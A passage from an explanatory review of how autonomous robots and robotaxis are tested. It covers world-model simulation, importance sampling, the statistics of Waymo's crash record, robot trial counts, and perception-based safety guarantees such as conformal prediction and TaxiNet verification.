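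The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. It also predicted that extra objects on the table would hurt the best policy least, a new background would hurt it more, and an unfamiliar object to handle would hurt it most. The researchers confirmed this order by building matching scenes in the real world.

The researchers then searched for unsafe behaviour in generated video. In one scene, the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!" led the gripper to touch a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it. Both happened again with real props. Generated video is useful for this kind of search even if the success rates it predicts are wrong, because engineers can confirm each suspected fault with a few careful physical trials. But the method can also miss faults. The paper reports that the generated videos had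 trouble showing contact, especially with small objects, and that in one video an object appeared from nowhere.

### Ranking policies and predicting failure rates

A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still be badly wrong about how often each one succeeds. If three policies really succeed 60%, 70% and 80% of the time and the simulator predicts 30%, 35% and 40%, the ranking is right and the correlation between predicted and real success rates is exactly 1. But the best policy's predicted failure rate is 60%, when its real failure rate is 20%. A developer can use such a simulator to choose between versions, but not to decide whether the best version is safe enough to sell.

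Other comparisons with real robots also suggest that world models are better at ranking policies than at predicting their absolute success rates. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success rates, with 20 real trials per policy. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that tasks were easier in its generated world than in reality, the opposite of the error in the Veo study. Developers therefore can't apply one standard correction to every world model.

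*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest correlation, 0.983 across six policies, but its test was easier than a full closed loop. Its world model received the actions each policy had produced in the corresponding real session, so the policy never had to respond to generated images. If a real robot dropped a cup and reached down for it, the recorded actions would already contain a clue that the first attempt had failed.

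Some studies compare generated video with an ordinary simulator, which allows many more trials. *PrimeSim* (2026) ranked eight policies in the right order, and its predicted success rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. That error is small for policies that succeed between 29% and 85% of the time, but it would be 28 times the failure rate of a policy that fails once in 1,000 attempts.

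Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, found much weaker agreement. They ran five policies on 20 tasks for two-armed robots in a conventional simulator and in seven world models. The best world model's success rates correlated at 0.60 with the simulator's, and the other six ranged from −0.31 to 0.26. Repeating the runs in the conventional simulator gave a correlation of 0.94, so chance explains little of the difference. None of the world models was much use for predicting the stage of a task at which each policy would fail.

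Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes that turn success into failure. For one policy, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut the success rate from 100% to zero, but four of the seven world models predicted an improvement. Across all such comparisons, 95% of predictions understated the size of the change. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because defining an operational design domain requires knowing where good performance ends.

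World models may miss failures because most of their training videos show robots succeeding. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a case where a robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the world model generated video of a clean lift. *RoboWorld* (2026) found a similar bias in software that grades the videos. The software sometimes rated attempts as successful or nearly successful when the scene had hardly changed.

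Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tried to correct a world model's bias toward predicting success. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, ran the altered versions to see which failed, and retrained the model on the results. Before retraining, the model rated 80% of failing attempts in one group of simulated tasks as likely successes. Across four retrained models, the figure averaged 38%. In tests with a real robot arm, it fell from 90% to 33%.

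The correction has a drawback, since one retrained model wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful attempts, up from 31%. In another group of tasks, the model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also predicted failure for 99% of the successes.

In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 324,000 generated video segments and concluded that following the robot's actions accurately over a long run matters more than visual realism. Testing a policy in the same world model it was trained in is also risky. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that the policy may exploit the model's errors, for example by relying on a physically impossible contact.

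A small number of real trials can correct a rate predicted in simulation. Suppose a simulator predicts 62% success over thousands of runs. Engineers repeat 80 of the simulated set-ups with the real robot, which succeeds 10 percentage points more often than the simulated one. The corrected estimate is 72%, and most of its uncertainty comes from the 80 pairs. This method works for common failures but not rare ones. If the robot breaks something once in 10,000 attempts, the 80 real trials will almost certainly include no breakages, so they can't correct the predicted breakage rate.

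### Searching for rare failures

Even in a perfect simulator, ordinary traffic would be an inefficient test because dangerous events are so rare. Testers can make these events more common and then adjust the results to account for the change, a method called importance sampling.

Let $P(x)$ be the probability of encounter $x$ in real traffic and $F(x)$ be 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. Testers draw $n$ encounters from a more dangerous distribution $Q$ and calculate

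$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

The ratio $P/Q$ gives less weight to crashes in encounters that the test made artificially common. The estimate is right on average because

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,F(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} = \sum_x P(x)\,F(x)$$

which is the crash rate in real traffic. The only condition is that $Q$ must include every encounter that could cause a crash.

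Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 encounters, and the automated car crashes in 10% of these cases and in no others. The true crash rate is one in 100,000. A simulation of 10,000 ordinary encounters has about a 90% chance of containing no crash at all. If testers instead make half of the encounters dangerous, they can expect 500 crashes. Each has a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$, so the estimate is

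$$\hat{p} = \frac{500\times 0.0002}{10{,}000} = 10^{-5}$$

with a standard error of about 4%. Ordinary sampling would need some 53 million encounters to be as precise.

Real traffic is harder because an encounter's weight is the product of one ratio for each decision by each vehicle. Twenty vehicles making 100 decisions each produce 2,000 ratios. If each ratio were 1.01, the weight would be about 440 million. A few runs with such large weights could dominate the estimate.

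Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, found a practical solution by training simulated drivers to create dangerous situations. They removed uneventful moments from the training data so that learning concentrated on the critical ones. During a test, the other vehicles mostly behave normally, which keeps most of the ratios at 1. The method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient while keeping the estimate unbiased. They also tested a real automated car this way on test tracks, where the dangerous traffic existed only in software. Michigan Engineering (2023) presents the main benefit as cheaper testing, because the car meets more rare events in less time.

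Many later studies, including the Veo researchers' work on unsafe scenes, search for failures without estimating how often they occur. *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs each unfamiliar driving scenario with a familiar one at the same place in the same traffic, so any drop in performance must come from the unfamiliar element. Such tests are good at finding faults to fix, but they can't produce a crash rate without the probabilities $P$ and $Q$.

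Importance sampling does produce a crash rate, but it is the rate in the simulator. In the example above, suppose dangerous cut-ins really happen three times in 10,000 encounters, and wet roads make the real car crash in 30% of them. The true rate is then nine times the estimate. Running ten million more simulated encounters would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. The estimate also leaves out any situation nobody has programmed, such as a patrol car weaving across the lanes to hold back traffic, however badly the car being tested would handle it.

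Developers can check some of a simulator's predictions against a fleet's records, because near misses are much more common than crashes. If the simulator predicts one emergency stop per 1,000 kilometres and the fleet records three over the same distance, there is little reason to trust the simulator's crash rate. It is more encouraging if the two agree on near misses, but the simulator could still be wrong about the last half-second, when tyre grip and the other driver's reaction determine whether the cars touch.

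## How many miles or trials are enough

Testing on real roads avoids the need to model tyre grip or other drivers' reactions. But serious crashes are rare, so a fleet has to drive a very long way before a lack of them is strong evidence of safety. A similar statistical problem applies to robot arms, which developers often judge on 50 attempts or fewer.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet drives $n$ miles without a death. If deaths happen independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of such a clean record is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

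$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If no events occur in $n$ miles, the 95% upper confidence limit on the event rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. A fleet with no deaths in 100 million miles could therefore have a true rate as high as about three deaths per 100 million miles, almost three times the US average for human drivers.

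The classic calculation comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years.

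Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers could easily fail this test. It would have 1.5 deaths on average in 275 million miles, and only a 22% chance of finishing with none. One death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

### Three serious crashes

Waymo has now driven almost that distance, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 on its public safety hub. The most severe category it reports, "serious injury or worse", covers crashes in which police recorded someone as incapacitated or killed. Waymo reports 95% fewer of these crashes (55 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

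The hub's summary doesn't show the number of crashes behind this percentage, but it is easy to recover. If human drivers would have had $E$ crashes and Waymo had $O$, then

$$E - O = 55, \qquad \frac{E-O}{E} = 0.948 \quad\Rightarrow\quad E \approx 58,\; O \approx 3$$

Three is such a small count that luck could easily have made it one or six. For a Poisson count, which describes independent rare events, the exact 95% interval for the underlying average is 0.62 to 8.77. An average of 0.62 would produce three or more events only 2.5% of the time, and an average of 8.77 would produce three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. These averages are about 1% and 15% of 58, so the 95% interval for the true reduction is 85% to 99%.

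The same calculation works for two earlier versions of the hub, with data to December 2025 and March 2026.

| Data to | Million miles | Reported reduction | Waymo crashes (implied) | Human crashes (implied) | 95% interval for reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 | 92% | 3 | 38 | 77% to 98% |
| March 2026 | 220.6 | 94% | 3 | 50 | 82% to 99% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 | 95% | 3 | 58 | 85% to 99% |

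Waymo (2026) announced the 94% figure in its June update, and the 95% figure made headlines in September, including Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). The percentage rose because the cars drove another 100 million miles with no more serious crashes counted. One more would have made it 93%. The recent count may still rise, because Waymo relies on police reports for this category and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication.

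Waymo's cars almost certainly have fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, since three against 58 is far too large a difference to be chance. How many fewer is much less certain. The interval for Waymo's rate runs from one serious crash every 31 million miles to one every 440 million.

Crash rates can be estimated more precisely for more common events. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, or about 183 against 1,024, with an interval of roughly 79% to 85%. An earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), found significantly lower rates of injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles to January 2025. The largest reduction was 96%, for injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

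Results for a single city can be much weaker than they look. The hub shows a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, where Waymo had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate in Atlanta could be as high as 1.6 times the human rate.

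### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

These comparisons depend on the expected number of human crashes as much as on Waymo's own count. To estimate the human number, Waymo's researchers take police-reported crashes and total vehicle mileage from state records for the counties where its cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They weight each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there, because crashes are more frequent on dense central streets than in suburbs.

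Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers should count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts only its own cars' miles, so the second rate is the right one to compare it with. Nationally, human drivers have 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the lower number would make robotaxis look much worse by comparison.

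Under-reporting is harder to handle. Robotaxi companies must report every crash with an alleged injury to NHTSA, but human drivers often don't tell the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, an estimate from a national study, and divides the police figure by 0.68. This raises the benchmark from 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to the benchmark would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo concedes that under-reporting may vary between cities. It applies no under-reporting correction to airbag or serious-injury crashes.

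Some differences remain that nobody can adjust for with public data. The mileage figures are annual averages, so the benchmark can't be matched to the hours when Waymo drives. This may bias the comparison against Waymo, because human crash rates are higher late at night and Waymo's cars have a larger share of their crashes in the dark than human drivers do. None of Waymo's cities in the data gets much snow.

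Waymo chose which outcomes to measure and which corrections and weighting to apply, and its staff wrote the main papers on the method. But the papers passed peer review, and the company publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes, so others can repeat the calculation with different choices.

### A second count by the insurers' institute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, did this in July 2026 with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started from 1,692 federal crash reports by all operators between 2021 and 2024. They removed duplicates, then incidents that were off public roads, under manual control or not really crashes, which left 736. They read the company's description of each and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

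Of these crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, with an interval of 60% to 75% for the reduction. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, the two rates were about the same.

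This result supports Waymo's main claim, but it also shows how much the benchmark matters. Without the correction for under-reporting, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Phoenix is 1.33 injury crashes per million miles, the same as the institute's. In San Francisco, Waymo's is about 4.6 and the institute's is 1.27. The benchmarks cover different years, but the main reason for the gap is probably geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other nearby places, whereas Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets where its cars drove. With the institute's benchmark and the usual correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco would become about 64%.

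Waymo's benchmark is probably more accurate here, because comparing cars in a dense city centre with drivers in its suburbs unfairly favours the drivers. But it also involves more modelling, which outsiders have to check. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests another possible explanation for the low figure in San Francisco, which is inconsistent judgement about whether a crash is reportable to the police.

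The institute's count isn't fully independent of Waymo either. It uses Waymo's mileage and relies heavily on descriptions written by operators. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured how much those descriptions can mislead by having a language model read them and comparing its answers with separate coded fields in the same reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded area of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the model's answer matched in only seven. The model also classified 46% of the crashes with a named police agency as unreportable because the descriptions didn't mention the police. The institute's researchers read the reports themselves and treated every recorded airbag deployment as reportable, so their errors may be smaller, but their count could still be missing crashes for the same reason.

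The federal data can also make robotaxis look worse than they are. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. A fleet operator has to collect any car that can't drive itself away, even if the damage is as slight as a broken sensor, so treating a tow as a sign of a severe crash would overstate the severity of robotaxi crashes.

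### Empty cars and average drivers

A robotaxi often has no one inside who can be hurt, unlike a human-driven car, which always has a driver. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 Waymo crashes, 31 of which involved empty cars. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger.

Jang estimates that driverless cars having no one inside explains about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Someone was injured in 66% of the human-driven crashes he compared and in 28% of the driverless ones, but the driverless figure was 44% when the car had someone inside. If Waymo's injury crashes rose in the same proportion, its 82% reduction would become about 72%. Also removing the correction for unreported human crashes would be too harsh, but it would still leave a reduction of about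 59%. These figures are rough because trips with passengers differ from empty ones in route and time of day.

Waymo replies that its injury counts include pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars, and that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo car itself are 95% below the benchmark. This is good evidence that empty seats don't explain the whole result, but it doesn't show how much of the injury reduction empty seats explain.

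Empty miles also matter because they add traffic, which Teoh and colleagues warn could reduce or even reverse the benefit to the public. Waymo says its cars would have to increase total mileage by more than 80% to cause more crashes overall, but the threshold should be much higher. If its injury crash rate really is 82% lower, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

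Another criticism is that the human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Streetsblog USA calls the human bar "way too low", and Teoh and colleagues say that beating it doesn't make a robotaxi safe. Waymo answers that it is measuring the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims from 25 million miles of Waymo driving with those of human drivers, including drivers of recent cars with newer safety equipment. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars, so newer safety equipment seems to explain little of the gap. Professional drivers would be another natural comparison, but Waymo says the public data are lacking. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) attempted this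 comparison for San Francisco with data on human ride-hail trips, when Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles to the state regulator.

### Operators that don't publish their mileage

No similar calculation is possible for Waymo's competitors, because companies don't have to report their mileage and, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo volunteers it. The institute counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Without the mileage, we can't tell whether 10 crashes is a poor record, as it would be over 2 million miles, or a good one, as it would be over 20 million.

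Jang avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crashes instead of their rate, which lets him include every operator. In rear-end collisions above a certain severity, automated vehicles hit the car in front about 0.12 times for each time they were hit from behind. For human drivers, that ratio is 1. Excluding the dominant operator gives a similar estimate, 0.14, but with an interval from zero to 0.45. Comparing the mix also can't show whether a fleet has twice as many crashes of every kind.

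Tesla claims that its customers' cars drive 200 million miles a day. At that rate, they would pass Waymo's total in about 33 hours. But people supervise those cars, so their crash rate can't be used to estimate that of a Tesla with nobody at the wheel. American crash reports don't cover the robotaxi fleets in Chinese cities, and there appears to be no public record that combines those fleets' mileage, their crashes and a local human benchmark.

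### What the total mileage hides

Waymo's 271 million miles combine driving by many software releases, some of them years old. Waymo defends the pooling on the grounds that smaller samples would have less statistical power, and says it uses other methods to decide whether each new release is safe.

If a release stays in service for six weeks, the fleet drives about 24 million miles on it. Human drivers would have about five serious-injury crashes over that distance. If the release has none, the rule of three shows only, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below 60% of theirs. A release three times as dangerous as Waymo's average so far would still have a 45% chance of getting through the six weeks without a serious-injury crash. Injuries of any kind would reveal the change sooner, since the expected number would rise from 16 to 48. But a new fault may not cause injuries at first, as the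 school-bus recall showed.

The hub also excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars entered closed lanes, so even a perfect score in its data would not measure how safely the cars drive on freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised the related objection that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The results in five areas make good results in a sixth more likely, but the human benchmark alone varies by a factor of four between Phoenix and San Francisco, and new cities may have snow or unfamiliar road layouts.

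Deaths are rarer still, and Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash among Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet no safer than those drivers would have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles on average, and none a third of the time. This human rate is about twice the one that Kalra and Paddock used, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. Over 271 million miles, it would give about six, so a count of zero or one would now be clear evidence of an improvement. But Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to compare deaths separately, and it includes them in the serious-injury category.

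All these intervals assume that crashes are independent, which may not be true for cars that share software. A fault might appear only once in a billion miles on average, but then cause 100 serious crashes across the fleet before anybody could stop it. Such a fault would add 0.1 serious crashes per million miles, about nine times Waymo's measured rate and nearly half the human benchmark. There would still be a 76% chance that it had not appeared in 271 million miles. No public evidence suggests that Waymo's software has such a fault, but the mileage can't rule it out.

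### Fifty attempts by a robot arm

For robots, the evidence comes from trials rather than miles. If a policy puts a cup on a shelf in 45 of 50 attempts, its measured success rate is 90%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 78% to 97%, so the policy might fail anywhere from about one time in thirty to about one time in five.

If a robot completes $n$ trials without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure probability $p$ at about $3/n$, because solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives $p \approx 3/n$ when $p$ is small. After 300 attempts without a failure, the rate could still be 1%. At that rate, a robot that handles 100 objects a day would drop or break one a day on average.

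Robots have an advantage over cars in testing because a developer can run many of them side by side. To show that breakages happen less than once in a million attempts, engineers need three million attempts without one. If each attempt takes two minutes, 100 robot arms working without pause would finish in six weeks. But if a person has to reset the scene and watch each attempt, the test takes 100,000 hours of work, or about 50 years for one full-time employee. The result would hold only for the cups, shelves, lighting and starting positions in the test.

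### Comparing two policies fairly

Most robot trials are meant to show that a new policy is better than an old one, which takes more attempts than people often expect. If one policy succeeds 45 times out of 50 and another 40 times, the difference could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 90% and 80%, testers need about 200 attempts with each policy.

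Picking the best of several versions by test score biases that score upward. Suppose a team trains ten versions that all have a true success rate of 80%, tests each 20 times and publishes the best score. On average, that score will be about 93%. The team can remove the bias by retesting the winner and reporting only the new result.

People can also influence the result without meaning to. A tester who knows that the new policy is running may put the cup in a slightly easier place, or count a wobbly placement as a success. If testers run the old policy only in the morning and the new one only in the afternoon, a change in the light or a loose gripper can look like a difference between the policies.

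The Toyota Research Institute dealt with these problems in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a study of policies trained on many different tasks. The researchers ran the policies in random order without telling the robot's operators which one was in control. They generally gave each policy 50 attempts at each real task and 200 at each simulated one, and they reported the uncertainty along with the success rates. Policies first trained on many tasks could learn a new one with a third to a fifth as much data as policies trained from scratch. The researchers also warned that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise because they use too few trials.

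Checking the score during the trials and stopping once the difference is significant saves time, but each check adds another chance of a false positive. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of declaring a difference between two equally good policies rises to about 14%.

Sequential tests allow the looks and keep the error rate under control. One kind works like a bet. The tester starts with one unit of money and stakes part of it on the new policy before each pair of attempts, at odds that are fair if the two policies are equal. If $M_t$ is the money after $t$ pairs, then for equal policies

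$$P\big(M_t \ge 20 \text{ at any time}\big) \le \frac{1}{20}$$

because nobody can expect to profit from fair bets, however they choose when to stop. A tester who stops on reaching 20 units is therefore wrong at most 5% of the time. If the new policy is much better, the money grows quickly and the test is short.

David Snyder, Asher Hancock and colleagues developed a sequential test for comparing robot policies in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025). The tester sets a maximum number of trials in advance, and the method calculates which running scores justify stopping early. It needed up to about a third fewer trials than earlier sequential tests, and the reduction was greatest when the policies were hard to tell apart. A test like this can end after a few dozen trials with a sound answer about which policy succeeds more often, but those trials may include no breakages,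 so the better policy's breakage rate can remain almost unknown.

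## Mathematical guarantees for control that relies on a camera

A mathematical proof can rule out rare failures that a few dozen trials could miss, because it covers every situation in a stated set. Control engineers have long proved such results for controllers that receive the machine's true state, such as its position and speed. Those proofs no longer apply when a controller relies on a camera, because it receives only a neural network's estimate of that state.

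### Proving a minimum gap

Suppose a car must stay at least 2 metres behind the car in front. In the worst case, the car in front brakes as hard as it can. If both cars can brake at $a$ and the follower takes $t$ seconds to respond, the follower needs a gap of

$$D = d_{\min} + vt + \frac{v^2 - v_L^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is its own speed, $v_L$ is the leader's, and $v$ is at least $v_L$. If both travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and the response takes half a second, $D$ is 14.5 metres. A follower that brakes fully as soon as the gap shrinks to $D$ will always stop in time. No test drives are necessary, because the equations cover every combination of speeds.

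The proof assumes that the controller receives the true gap. Engineers cannot extend it to a camera because nobody has an equation that relates every possible image to the gap, including images taken at dusk, in rain or through a dirty windscreen.

### Perception contracts

Engineers usually handle this with a perception contract, an explicit assumption about how wrong the estimate can be. The simplest contract is the assumption that the estimated gap $\hat d$ is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true gap $d$. Engineers then prove that the controller is safe for every true gap within $\varepsilon$ of the estimate.

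The smallest possible true gap is $\hat d-\varepsilon$, so the car must brake when $\hat d$ falls to $D+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 3 metres, that threshold is 17.5 metres. If the estimate is 3 metres too low, the car brakes at a true gap of 20.5 metres, or $D+2\varepsilon$. If the software may also overestimate the leader's speed by 1 metre per second, the car needs another 4 metres.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) gives the two conditions a contract must meet. Conformance means that the real perception software stays within the contract's error limit. Correctness means that the controller keeps the system safe for any error the contract allows. Engineers can prove correctness without analysing the perception network, but they usually have to check conformance on data. The contract still gives the perception team a requirement they can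 test, such as "within 3 metres".

Miao and colleagues also used contracts while a simulated car was driving. Their software worked out the set of states that could have produced each estimate, and the controller acted on the most dangerous one. They tested this in 45 scenarios, some with rain or fog, in which a camera-based cruise control had broken its safety rules. The method prevented the violation in 33 of them and lengthened journeys by 2.8% on average. They attribute the 12 failures to poor conformance, meaning that the true state was not always in the set their software had learned from data.

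### Control barrier functions

Full braking at a threshold is safe but unpleasant. A control barrier function allows gentler corrections. It is a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and for which some command $u$ always satisfies

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\kappa\,h(x)$$

The margin $h$ may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. A safety filter replaces the planner's command with the nearest one that meets this condition.

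For car following, let $h = d - d_{\min} - Tv$, which asks for 2 metres plus $T$ seconds of travel. The gap changes at a rate of $v_L - v$, so the condition limits the car's acceleration to

$$u \le \frac{v_L - v + \kappa h}{T}$$

Suppose a car travelling at 25 metres per second is 50 metres behind one travelling at 20, with $T$ at 1.5 seconds and $\kappa$ at 0.5 per second. The acceleration limit is 0.17 metres per second squared, so the filter reduces a request to accelerate at 1 to 0.17. If the gap is 40 metres, the limit is −3.2, which requires firm braking.

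Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, adapted the condition to an estimated state $\hat x$ that is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\dot h(\hat x,u) - \varepsilon\big(L_1 + L_2\lVert u\rVert\big) \ge -\kappa\,h(\hat x)$$

The constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ measure how fast the terms of the original condition can change with the state. In the example, if only the gap is uncertain, the new condition is the original with $h$ replaced by $h-\varepsilon$. With an error of up to 3 metres, the car at 50 metres must now brake gently, at 0.8 metres per second squared.

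The theorem makes strong assumptions, including that each image determines the state uniquely. This assumption fails when a van could be hiding a child, because the image is the same whether or not the child is there. The definition also puts no limit on the command, so engineers must separately show that the brakes can carry out the filter's commands.

Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, with a camera-based model trained on 800 images and an assumed error limit $\varepsilon$ of 0.2. An ordinary filter let the machine leave its safe set, while the robust one kept it inside. The largest estimation error in the robust run was 0.201, just over $\varepsilon$, so the theorem did not strictly cover the run. The researchers also estimated $L_1$ and $L_2$ by sampling, which can miss the true maximum.

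### Where ε comes from

The largest error in a test set is a poor choice for $\varepsilon$, because the next image may produce a larger error. Dean and colleagues derived a bound that tightens with more training examples near the current state, but they justified it only for one class of simple regression models.

Conformal prediction works with any network. Engineers collect $N$ images for which they have measured the true state, calculate the network's error on each, and sort these calibration errors from smallest to largest, $e_{(1)} \le \dots \le e_{(N)}$. For a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, they set

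$$\varepsilon = e_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

With 999 images and a failure rate of 1%, $\varepsilon$ is the 990th smallest error. The error on a new image then satisfies

$$P(e_{\text{new}} \le \varepsilon) \ge 1-\alpha$$

If the new error is of the same kind as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, so it has a 99% chance of being among the first 990. With fewer than 99 images, $k$ exceeds $N$ and the method gives no finite bound at 99%.

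Formally, "no different in kind" means that the $N+1$ errors are exchangeable, i.e. every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds when the images are drawn independently from the same conditions, but not under distribution shift. If engineers calibrate in summer and the car drives in snow, the new errors will rank near the top far more than 1% of the time.

Even without a shift, the 99% is an average over all images. If dusk accounts for 5% of images, the bound could hold for only 89.5% of those and 99.5% of the rest. Calibrating each condition separately can address this. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) does so for robots that follow one another by camera. Their errors grow near the edge of the image, so a single worst-case bound would make them too cautious everywhere else. The bound also doesn't limit how large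 the remaining errors can be, so in the other 1% of images the estimate could be off by 4 metres or by 40.

### From one image to a whole drive

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 500 in 50 seconds. If the error bound holds with 99% probability at each step, it will fail five times on average over those 500 steps. If the failures were independent, the chance of completing all 500 steps without one would be $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%.

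Real errors are not independent, since successive images look alike. Even without independence, the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the chances at each step. Here that sum is 500%, so the bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee 99% for the whole drive with this bound, engineers would need 99.998% at each step. That takes at least 49,999 exchangeable calibration images, and $\varepsilon$ would be close to the largest error among them.

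A better method is to treat each drive as one example and record only its largest error. With 99 calibration drives, the largest of the 99 recorded values bounds the error throughout a new drive with 99% probability. But engineers would need 999,999 calibration drives to get a bound that fails on only one drive in a million, so it's still hard to prove from limited mileage that failures are rare.

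Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, refined this by finding a separate error bound for each region of the state space. They then calculated every state the machine could reach if its errors stayed within those bounds. One test used Mountain Car, a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill, with a network estimating its position from blurred images. The bounds were meant to hold over 90 steps in 95% of runs, and did so in 95.2% of 2,000 new runs. The calculated ranges of position were about 20% narrower than with the best earlier method, but took 256 hours to compute instead of 48. They also applied the method to a tenth-scale racing car with lidar.

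Their calibration runs used the same controller as the runs they wanted to guarantee. This need to match controllers is a practical constraint on anyone who uses conformal prediction in a control loop. If engineers use a new $\varepsilon$ to make a car brake earlier, the car will record different images, and the old calibration may no longer apply.

### What researchers proved about TaxiNet

The best-studied example is TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway or taxiway. The network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset and heading from images taken by a camera on the wing, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer.

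In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues replaced the camera with a second network that generates runway images. Its inputs are the aircraft's offset and heading, plus two numbers for other variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Together, the two networks turn just four numbers into a steering command, which makes them simple enough for existing verification software to analyse. They divided the possible offsets and headings into 16,384 cells and calculated where the aircraft could go from each.

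The proof shows that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting offset if its heading error is reasonably small, and that it settles near the centre within 16 seconds. The proof is inconclusive when the aircraft starts near the edge and points outwards.

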